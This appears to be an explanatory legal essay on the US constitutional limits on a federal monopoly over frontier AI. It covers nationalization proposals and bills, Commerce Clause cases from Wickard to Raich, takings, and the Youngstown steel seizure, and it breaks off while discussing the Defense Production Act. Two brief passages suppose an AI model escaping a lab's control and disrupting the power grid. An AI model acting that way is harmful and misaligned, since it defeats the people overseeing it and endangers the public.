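# US constitutional limits on a federal monopoly over frontier AI development

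## What a federal monopoly on frontier AI would require and which constitutional rules apply

A federal monopoly over frontier AI would allow only the United States government, or a project it controls, to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such monopoly exists. Private companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the leading American models. Since about 2024, a number of writers and a few legislators have argued that such models may become too dangerous, or too useful in war, to stay in private hands. The usual comparison is with nuclear technology, which Congress put under government control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

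Because no article of the Constitution covers government monopolies, the limits on a federal one come from general rules: the Constitution's list of congressional powers, the division of authority between Congress and the president, the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the Fifth Amendment's protection of property and fair procedure. Which of these rules matter depends on what the government does.

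To create a monopoly, the government would have to stop private parties from training frontier models, either with a flat ban or with a license that nobody outside its own project can get. Unless it wants to start from nothing, it would also have to bring the existing labs' machines, models, knowledge and people into a government program. These steps raise different legal problems. A ban restricts what research people may do but transfers nothing to the government, while absorbing a lab transfers a great deal of property, for which the owners will want to be paid. The government can take one step without the other, as most of the proposals in circulation would have it do.

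### Who has proposed what

The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals human reasoning). The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not insist on state ownership. He wrote that the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, and that Congress would probably be involved because the project would require trillions of dollars. He also expected companies to pursue civilian uses privately after the first dangerous period. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic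 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Others want outright public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should take them over, run their research as a national lab and run their data centers something like a water utility. Their proposal allows for "any remaining private labs", so it would not create a federal monopoly.

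The government could also gain control of AI companies step by step while they stay private, which people in the field call soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a sequence that starts with reporting duties and model testing, then moves to conditions on training runs and releases, then to classified development and government priority on chips and power, and only then, perhaps after a crisis, to a formal takeover. By that account, soft nationalization is already under way. A presidential order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models but set up a voluntary 30-day process for officials to examine them before release. Partial ownership is also under discussion. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan for public shares in AI companies, and President Trump has warmed to the general idea, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump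 agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Opponents reject any move toward government control. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) treats it as the familiar call for central management that follows every big communications technology.

### Bills in Congress

Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the prominent bills would make the federal government the only developer of frontier AI.

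The closest bill on the prohibition side is one that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. The bill would also pause other advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the result a permit system, in which the department could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changes.

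So private labs would continue to operate under license, and the summary names no federal developer to replace them. Two details could still bring the bill closer to creating a monopoly. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which, read literally, might cover models already on sale. Courts also ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government, though "entity" is vaguer. If the final wording did not bind federal agencies, the Pentagon could build systems that the bill prohibits everyone else from building.

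Two other texts explicitly mention nationalization, but only as something to study. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying, and draw up options, including "potential nationalization," for use if superintelligence looks likely. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the same phrase, which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate policy.

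Two lighter proposals would restrain private parties without creating a government AI developer. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers.

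In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By November 11, Wilkins was reporting that the bill was gaining support in the incoming Democratic majority, though moderates had not committed to it. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

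### What a lab is made of

"Taking over a lab" is too coarse a phrase for legal purposes, because a lab is made up of different kinds of things. Some of it resembles heavy industry. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, lists land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing hardware. Other parts are information, such as model weights and training code. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they are enough to run it. Training code is the human-written software that produces the weights. A lab also includes unpublished research results, investors' shares and staff.

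| Part of a lab | Constitutional rule that protects it | How settled the protection is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Fifth Amendment: payment for a taking | Well settled |
| Model weights | Fifth Amendment, as trade secrets; First Amendment only if weights count as speech | Supreme Court support for the property claim; the speech claim is doubtful |
| Training code | First Amendment, as human writing; Fifth Amendment, as a trade secret | Some lower-court support for the speech claim |
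| Unpublished research | First Amendment, against orders not to publish; Fifth Amendment, as a trade secret | Strong, with a possible exception for grave security threats |
| Company shares | Fifth Amendment: payment for a taking | Well settled for outright seizure |
| Staff | Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude; First Amendment for what they say and write | Well settled, apart from the military draft |

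Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright does not cover model weights because it requires a human author, and a mathematical training process is not one. Labs therefore rely on trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

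The staff may matter most, and the government has the least control over them. It can buy chips, shares and model weights, but it ordinarily cannot keep a researcher who wants to leave. jhallard argues that a lab stays at the frontier only if it has the knowledge of a handful of specific people, and that a model handed over under pressure would stop being a frontier model within about three months. This is one insider's thought experiment, not a measurement, but it suggests that the assets the Constitution lets the government buy are the ones that lose value fastest.

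### The three questions a court asks

When someone challenges a federal measure, the analysis runs in a rough order.

Congress may act only under powers that the Constitution lists. The most obvious basis for a ban on private training is the Commerce Clause, the part of Article I that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The powers to spend and to raise armed forces would also help support a federal AI program. The Necessary and Proper Clause gives Congress the means to carry out its listed powers but, as *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) points out, does not add new ones.

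To impose a monopoly without a new law from Congress, the president would need authority from an existing statute or from the Constitution. The statute cited most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give defense orders priority and direct industrial supplies. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether he could do so depended on exactly what he demanded. Federal ownership would be harder to justify under the act, since a Lawfare analysis of the Pentagon's purchases of company shares finds no clear basis for them there. Mark and Scher point out that agencies also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or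 political importance. They conclude that even a licensing system for AI would need new legislation. A law that plainly ordered a monopoly would remove most of this difficulty.

Does the measure violate a right? A law within Congress's power can still fail here, and the answer turns on a handful of tests.

### The tests

When reviewing most economic regulation, a court asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. A safety-based ban on large training runs would almost certainly pass that test. Labs will therefore try to show that the law burdens speech, because courts would then apply a much stricter standard.

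Strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A statute that banned only papers on how to make models refuse military orders would face this test because it singles out a subject. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than necessary. A cap on the computing power in any private training run, whatever the model's subject, would probably get intermediate scrutiny if a court thought that training involved expression.

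A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, such as a requirement that scientists get federal clearance before posting a paper on training methods. Mark and Scher consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They consider a licensing scheme for releasing models an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow because licensing comes with procedural safeguards. But they assume a careful private lab could get a license. A monopoly would refuse every applicant, so judges might well scrutinize it more closely.

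A taking is government acquisition of private property, or regulation so severe that it counts as acquisition. If soldiers carried a lab's chips off to a federal data center, that would be a taking. Regulation is harder to judge. Musser describes a two-step test. A rule that wipes out all economically beneficial use of the property is automatically a taking. For anything less, a court weighs the loss in value, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the "character" of the government's action, a factor whose meaning Musser calls "often mysterious". The government owes just compensation for a taking, normally the property's fair market value. For the chips, that is what a willing buyer would have paid at the time of the seizure, not what the lab hoped to earn with them.

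Due process here means the right to notice and a hearing before the government takes away liberty or property, or afterwards in urgent cases. In its March 2026 suit, Anthropic alleged that the government began cancelling its contracts without notice, a hearing or a chance to respond, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The right covers only what a person already holds, so Mark and Scher regard it as a small obstacle to licensing and advise regulators to define what a lab is entitled to, and from when. It would matter more in a takeover, because the lab already owns what the government wants.

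### Limits that void and limits that charge

The consequences of a violation depend on which rule the government breaks. If Congress lacks the power, or a law fails a First Amendment test, the measure is void even if the government pays compensation. If only the president lacks the authority, the order is invalid, but Congress can pass a statute authorizing the president to reissue it. A due process violation usually delays the government, which must give notice and hold a hearing but may then reach the same decision.

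The Takings Clause lets the government take property for public use if it pays just compensation, and national defense would surely qualify as a public use. But a law that gives owners no way to collect compensation can be struck down. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, as Musser recounts, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no mechanism for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a federal pesticide scheme that sent disputes over the value of trade secrets to arbitration first. A federal AI statute would be easier to defend than the Massachusetts law because the Tucker Act already lets owners sue the United States for compensation. The compensation would be very large, however. Schneier and Sanders note that when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, there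 was talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

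## Gonzales v. Raich and the power of Congress to ban private AI training

The Commerce Clause is the most likely basis for a federal ban on private training, and it plainly covers a company that sells AI across the country. It is harder to say whether it covers training that happens inside one state and leads to no sale. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a dispute that began with six cannabis plants, is the leading decision on that kind of activity.

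### Six plants in California

California voters legalized medical cannabis in 1996, but federal law still banned it. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 puts cannabis in Schedule I, its strictest class, and bans growing or possessing it outside federally approved research. Diane Monson, a Californian, grew her own on her doctor's recommendation. In August 2002, county officers and federal drug agents came to her home. The county officers concluded that she was obeying state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents cut down her plants. Monson read California's medical cannabis law aloud while they did it, according to SCOTUSblog.

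She sued with Angel Raich, whose two caregivers grew cannabis for her for free and whose doctor thought that going without it could kill her. They accepted that Congress could ban the drug trade, and argued only that it could not ban cannabis that patients grew or received within one state, under state law, and never bought or sold. A federal appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) starts from the premise that cannabis is fungible, meaning that one grower's crop is as good as another's. A large interstate market for it existed, legal or not, and home-grown cannabis could easily enter that market. Congress could conclude that exempting home growers would leave a gap in its regulation of the drug. Stevens called the Court's task "a modest one". The justices had to decide only whether Congress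 had a rational basis for thinking that patients like Monson affected the national market, not whether they actually did.

The scheme that survived in *Raich* looks much like a federal monopoly. Congress closed the market to everyone except those the government approved. For decades, until 2021, researchers could lawfully get American-grown cannabis only from a University of Mississippi farm under federal contract.

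### 239 bushels of wheat

Stevens took his reasoning from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small Ohio farm and grew some winter wheat. To hold up wheat prices, a 1938 statute limited how much each farm could grow, and the government allotted him 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23 acres, and the extra 11.9 yielded 239 bushels, on which he owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in total.

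Filburn objected that Congress was regulating what a farmer grew and used on his own land. The Court assumed for argument's sake that the wheat would never reach a buyer, and still ruled against him. A farmer who feeds his own wheat to his chickens does not buy wheat, so demand falls. One farm alone makes no difference, but on-farm use across the country varied by an amount equal to more than 20 percent of average national production. Courts call this reasoning aggregation. If everyone in the same position doing the same thing would substantially affect the interstate market, Congress may regulate each person, however small their share.

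Filburn also complained that the law pushed farmers into buying what they could grow for themselves. The Court answered that regulation always restrains some people's self-interest for the benefit of others, and that Congress should weigh the competing interests.

### Where aggregation stops

Unlimited aggregation would let Congress regulate almost any activity, since almost anything affects the economy if enough people do it. The limit comes mainly from two decisions.

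In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1990 federal ban on guns in school zones, under which prosecutors had charged a twelfth-grader who carried a handgun into his San Antonio high school. The Court sorted the commerce power into three categories: Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, meaning the routes and networks that trade uses; regulate and protect its instrumentalities, such as aircraft, and the people and goods moving in it; and regulate activities that substantially affect it. Only the third category could have covered the ban, and it did not, because carrying a gun into a school is not economic activity. The ban was also not part of a larger regulation of a market, and it lacked a "jurisdictional element", which would have required prosecutors to prove some link to interstate commerce in each case.

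Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence. This time Congress had compiled extensive findings on the economic damage. The Court found these insufficient because they relied on a long chain of causes from each assault to lost work, medical bills and reduced trade. The same reasoning would let Congress regulate any violent crime, or even marriage and divorce.

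The government won *Raich* because the majority considered growing cannabis an economic activity. The majority relied on a dictionary definition of economics as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called "breathtaking" in her dissent. She also objected that the ruling would reward Congress for writing the broadest statute it could, since a ban on local activity that might be struck down on its own would be upheld as part of a comprehensive scheme. A lawyer would now advise the drafters of an AI bill to put a ban on private training inside such a scheme.

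### Two training runs

Suppose a company trains a frontier model on chips that it rents in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, and sells access to customers in every state. Congress can regulate this company without aggregating its activity with anyone else's. The company rents equipment across state lines, moves data and model weights between data centers, and sells its product over a national network, so all three of the *Lopez* categories apply. Arguing that a monopoly abolishes the private market instead of regulating it would not help the company. Stevens wrote in a *Raich* footnote that Congress wanted to protect the wheat market and destroy the marijuana market, but that this difference had no constitutional significance.

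Suppose a university group in Ohio trains a model on the university's own machines, uses it for its own research and sells nothing. The group resembles Monson, and a court would have to decide whether its work is economic. Under the *Raich* definition it probably is, because the group produces something that companies elsewhere sell. The group would answer that research is not commerce and that a model is not a commodity like wheat. It could add that the *Lopez* majority worried specifically about federal control of education.

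The scale of frontier training weakens the group's position. A training run large enough to count as frontier AI would need many chips and large amounts of electricity, and the university would have to buy at least the chips from out of state. A small experiment would look more local, but a ban limited to frontier AI would not cover it.

If the court found the work noneconomic, the government could still rely on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Raich*. In his view, Congress's power over local activity comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause and extends to noneconomic activity if leaving that activity unregulated would undercut the regulation of an interstate market. Only Scalia signed that opinion, but its central phrase comes from *Lopez*.

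### What Congress would have to find

Congress would not strictly need to make findings about how private AI training affects interstate commerce. In *Raich*, Justice Stevens wrote that the Court had never required detailed findings before Congress could legislate. But under *Lopez*, findings are useful when an activity's effect on commerce is not obvious, and the effect of AI training is less obvious at a university laboratory than at a company with paying customers.

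*Morrison* suggests that the subject of the findings matters more than their number. Most advocates of a monopoly are worried about catastrophe: a model that helps someone build a weapon, or one that escapes control. A finding that such a disaster would hurt the national economy comes uncomfortably close to the reasoning the Court rejected in *Lopez* and *Morrison*. A court might accept it anyway, given the size of the harm, but findings about the market would be safer. The opening sections of the Controlled Substances Act offer a model. Adapted to AI, they might run roughly as follows:

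- Companies sell access to frontier models in a national and international market, and they buy the chips for training in one as well.
- A model that a university trains for its own use can replace commercial access that it would otherwise buy, as Filburn's wheat replaced wheat from the market.
- Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them and send them to another state at little cost, and an inspector cannot reliably tell from the weights where someone trained them or for what purpose.
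- An exemption for local, noncommercial training would lead companies to move their training into nonprofit bodies, which would defeat the rules for everyone else.

Congress would be wise to support its findings with evidence. O'Connor dismissed the drug findings as "bare declarations" unsupported by data, and a future majority might agree with her. For AI, the last point on the list would need the most support, since it is a prediction about behavior under a law that does not yet exist.

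Congress could also add the jurisdictional element that the school-zone law lacked. After *Lopez*, it re-enacted that law to cover only guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, and lower courts have upheld the new version. An AI statute could ban training on chips that have crossed a state or national border. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American labs use, so the clause would exempt almost nobody.

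### A lab that would rather close

Another limit on the commerce power concerns compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court considered the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Chief Justice John Roberts and, in a separate opinion, the four justices who dissented from the judgment held that the commerce power did not support the requirement. Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate commerce presupposes some commerce to regulate, so Congress may not push people into a market to regulate them there. He distinguished Filburn because Filburn was already growing wheat. The requirement survived because Roberts and the other four justices upheld the penalty as a tax. Some lawyers therefore question whether the Commerce Clause part of the decision binds lower courts, but any future challenger would rely on it.

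Whether *NFIB* would protect a lab that preferred shutting down to joining a federal program depends on what the government ordered. If Congress banned private training, *NFIB* would not help, because the lab could obey by doing nothing. A rule that anyone who trains frontier models must do so inside the federal project would probably survive *NFIB* too, since it attaches a condition to an activity the lab could give up.

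An order requiring a lab to keep building models for the government, even if it wanted to close, would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The government would argue that the lab, unlike a person without insurance, is already in the market. The lab would reply that it is leaving. *NFIB* does not establish how long someone who has been active in a market can be commanded this way, and a lab that had already shut down would have the better argument.

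Even a complete win on this point would protect little beyond the lab's choice to stop working. *NFIB* limits Congress's power under the Commerce Clause, and under the Necessary and Proper Clause when Congress uses it to support commerce regulation. It does not stop the government from taking the chips and weights of a lab that has shut down and paying for them. It also leaves room for taxes and for measures under the defense powers, which have supported military conscription since the First World War. But the government would get the weights without a willing team, and if jhallard is right, those weights would soon fall behind the frontier.

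### Defense, spending and taxes

Several other powers of Congress bear on a monopoly, but they are better suited to building a federal AI project than to excluding rivals. The powers to raise armies and maintain a navy would support a military program on almost any scale. The government may also run a business that grows out of such a program. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Court allowed the government to sell electricity from a dam built under a defense statute.

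Congress's defense powers can also justify restrictions on private conduct. In 1948, well after the fighting had ended, the Court upheld federal rent control under the war power, though it warned that the effects of war last so long that this power could swallow Congress's other powers. Congress invoked both defense and commerce to justify its nuclear monopoly, and a careful drafter would do the same for AI.

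Congress would fund the project through its spending power. It could also attach conditions to contracts and research grants, such as barring a university that takes federal money from training frontier models. A lab that took no federal money could ignore such conditions, so the spending power alone cannot create a monopoly.

Taxes can come closer, because nobody can decline them. Federal drug control began as taxation. As the *Raich* majority recounts, the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 did not outlaw the drug, but its paperwork and prohibitively high taxes largely shut down the trade. Congress could likewise tax large private training runs so heavily that none would be worth doing. But courts limit such taxes. The Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional* quotes *NFIB*'s description of the taxing power as a power to make people pay money into the Treasury,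 "no more". In 1922 the Court struck down a tax on employers of child labor as a penalty in disguise. The tax was heavy, it fell only on employers who knew they were using children, and the Labor Department helped enforce it. A ruinous charge on firms that knowingly exceed a computing threshold, with Energy Department inspectors checking their data centers, would have the same features. Today Congress would have little reason to risk having such a tax struck down, since the commerce power lets it ban the training openly.

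### Bank notes and letters

Congress has reserved a whole field for federal authority before, as it did with paper money. Before the Civil War, banks with state charters issued most of the country's paper money. In the 1860s Congress created a national currency and then put a 10 percent tax on the state bank notes that banks paid out. The Veazie Bank of Maine argued that the tax was so heavy that Congress's real purpose was to destroy the notes. In *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), the Supreme Court upheld the tax. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had promoted the new currency as Treasury secretary, wrote that courts could not strike down a tax for being too high. He added that because Congress had provided a national currency, it could restrain the circulation of anything that competed with it. Banks soon stopped issuing state notes.

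The second half of Chase's reasoning, that Congress can build a national system and then protect it from competitors, is more tempting to apply to AI than the first, but the Constitution gives Congress express powers over money and has no clause about computing. After *Veazie*, national banks, which were private companies with federal charters, still issued notes alongside the government. The precedent therefore fits a scheme in which existing labs work under federal control better than one in which the state owns everything.

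The postal monopoly goes further, since a government body runs the service and criminal law keeps competitors out. The Constitution empowers Congress "to establish Post Offices and post Roads" but doesn't say that the power is exclusive. Congress made it exclusive by statute, and tightened the law in the 1840s after private carriers began undercutting the post office. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld the monopoly against Patricia and Paul Brennan, who ran a cheap letter-delivery service in Rochester, New York, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

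The postal monopoly shows that a federal monopoly is not unconstitutional merely because it is a monopoly, but the precedent is limited. It rests on an express power and covers the carriage of letters, with exceptions for heavy or expensive ones, while leaving people free to write what they like. In 1878 the Court said that Congress could refuse to carry certain printed matter but could not stop people from shipping it by other means. A ban on training might restrict the making of the model itself, which would raise First Amendment questions.

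### Challenges to Raich since 2024

Many lawyers and some judges dislike *Raich*. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in 2005, warning that if Congress could regulate Monson's plants, it could regulate "virtually anything". In 2021 he wrote that federal tolerance of state-legal cannabis had undermined the decision's reasoning. Two groups of litigants have recently asked courts to overrule or narrow it.

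Four cannabis businesses brought *Canna Provisions v. Bondi* in Massachusetts. They argued that the factual basis for *Raich* had disappeared now that more than two dozen states allow adults to use the drug, as MJBizDaily's *US Supreme Court rejects federal marijuana prohibition challenge* reports. They lost in the trial court and then in the First Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, as most people expected while *Raich* remained good law. At the Supreme Court, the *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2025) supported them by directly attacking the rational-basis test. The justices refused the case in December 2025. It failed to get the four votes it needed, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025), and Harris Sliwoski's *Canna Provisions v. Bondi* notes that no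 justice published a dissent. The refusal sets no precedent, but it left *Raich* in force.

The other challenge is to an 1868 law that makes it a felony to distill spirits at home, even for a hobbyist willing to pay the tax. In July 2024 a federal judge in Texas held that neither the taxing power nor the Commerce Clause supported the ban, according to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States*. The Fifth Circuit affirmed on April 10, 2026, but only on the taxing power. As Somin (2026) points out in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, the court did not consider the Commerce Clause, which limits the ruling's usefulness to opponents of federal power. Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban, over one dissent, as a necessary and proper way to collect the liquor tax.

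John Ream, the Ohio brewpub owner who lost in the Sixth Circuit, asked the Supreme Court to take up *Raich* as well. The *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Ohio and 14 Other States* (Wilson, Sridharan and Carney, 2026) supported him. The government preferred the Texas case and urged the justices to avoid the commerce question, which it said was not part of its current arguments. Ream's lawyers called this "attempted evasion" in their *Reply Brief* (2026). The Court took the Texas case on October 19 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*). The question is whether the ban is necessary and proper to the taxing power.

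The Court will therefore probably not rule on *Raich* in this case, which it should decide by about the middle of 2027, but it could still weaken *Raich* indirectly. If the justices read "necessary and proper" narrowly for taxes, litigants will ask for the same reading in commerce cases, and Scalia's account of *Raich* depends on those words. The university group would gain most from that, while the company with customers in every state would gain almost nothing, because Congress could reach its sales even if the Court overruled *Raich*.

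## The 1952 steel seizure and the limits on a president acting without Congress

Congress could probably ban most private frontier training, but it moves slowly, and a president who feared a dangerous model or a Chinese lead might not want to wait. The leading Supreme Court decision on whether a president can take over an industry without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose from a labor dispute during the Korean War.

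### Fifty-five days

The steel companies' contracts with the United Steelworkers were running out by the end of 1951. The union wanted a raise, and the companies would not pay one unless federal price controllers let them charge much more for steel. Months of mediation failed, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett warned that a stoppage would endanger the American troops fighting in Korea.

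A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers, acting for the United States. Truman reported the seizure the next morning to Congress, which took no action.

The companies sued. In the trial court, a Justice Department lawyer argued that only elections and impeachment limited the president's executive power. Judge David Pine ruled for the companies on April 30, though an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, 6–3. The union then went on strike for 53 days.

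### Black's reasoning

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

Two statutes let the president take private property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Black also pointed out that when Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley labor law in 1947, it considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes.

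Black held that the president's constitutional power to command the armed forces does not include taking over factories at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not give Truman that power either, because he was not carrying out a law. Like a statute, his order gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy and authorized an official to make rules under it.

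All five justices who sided with Black wrote their own opinions, according to Annenberg Classroom, and most were less strict than Black's. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* says that only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted that a seizure always needs specific authority. Justice Tom Clark thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not set a procedure. He voted against Truman because Congress had set one and Truman had ignored it.

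Douglas also argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise and spend public funds. This argument would be stronger for labs with trillion-dollar valuations, since no president could pay that much without an appropriation.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he wrote that this experience had shaped his views more than the conventional legal materials had. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

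- If Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". It can survive only if the Constitution gives the president that power and denies Congress any right to interfere.

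Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had legislated on seizures and Truman had not followed its rules. The government had quoted Jackson's own defense of Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant. He answered that the aircraft company, unlike the steel companies, was under direct contract to supply the military. Some frontier labs also hold Pentagon contracts, so government lawyers could try again to rely on the 1941 seizure. But a lab that agrees to provide access to a model has not agreed to hand over the company.

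Suppose a president orders OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to transfer their model weights, data centers and research teams to a single project under the Energy Department. If Congress had authorized the merger by statute, the order would fall in Jackson's first category. The labs could no longer argue that the president had acted alone, though they could still argue that the statute exceeded the commerce power or violated the First or Fifth Amendment.

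Without such a statute, the president's lawyers would argue that a federal monopoly falls in the twilight zone, because Congress has never decided who should own frontier AI and the bills mentioning nationalization never became law. Their best precedent would be *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the Tehran hostages. No statute directly authorized the suspension, but presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for well over a century and Congress had accepted the practice. Congress has no comparable record of accepting forced mergers of American companies.

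An emergency could still strengthen the president's case. If a model had escaped a lab's control and was disrupting the power grid, courts would be unlikely to stop the president from shutting down data centers for a week. A permanent merger would be much harder to justify as an emergency measure, because Congress would have time to act.

The labs would argue for Jackson's third category. When Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 1953, it let the president's power to requisition property expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It kept a different seizure statute, with conditions attached. A court could infer that Congress had considered when a president may take over a plant and had not included the takeover of an AI lab. The government would reply that Congress did not forbid seizures by letting a wartime power expire. The labs seem to have the stronger argument, since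 Jackson drew a similar inference in 1952 from statutes that did not mention steel strikes.

A quick court ruling would matter more than it did in 1952. Sawyer could return the mills intact because the companies' own managers had kept running them. But if engineers from three rival labs had spent two months reading each other's training code, no court could restore the secrecy. The labs would therefore ask for an injunction on the first day, and much might depend on whether a single trial judge granted it.

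### How Wilson took the railroads

President Woodrow Wilson had taken over a larger industry, the railroads, during the First World War, and the courts allowed it. By late 1917 freight cars were jamming the eastern lines and holding up supplies for the war in Europe. Wilson put most of the railroads under federal control from December 28, with his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

Wilson acted under a statute, an Army spending law of August 1916 that let the president take possession of transportation systems in time of war. In March 1918 Congress added the Federal Control Act, which promised each railroad a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The act required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the formal end of the war, and they went back to their owners on March 1, 1920. When North Dakota objected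 that federal officials were overriding its freight rates, the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government.

So the railroad seizure belongs in Jackson's first category, and it was not an isolated case. In his *Youngstown* concurrence, Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures of industrial or transport facilities, always with limits. If Congress wanted a temporary federal takeover of the labs, it could copy most of the 1918 design. But it would need a different payment formula, because one based on past operating income would pay almost nothing to a lab that had lost money for years.

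### What the Defense Production Act covers

A president without a new statute would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act. Under Title I, which contains the act's main compulsory powers, the president can require a company to accept a defense order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power, attaching it to roughly 300,000 orders a year. A company that willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison.

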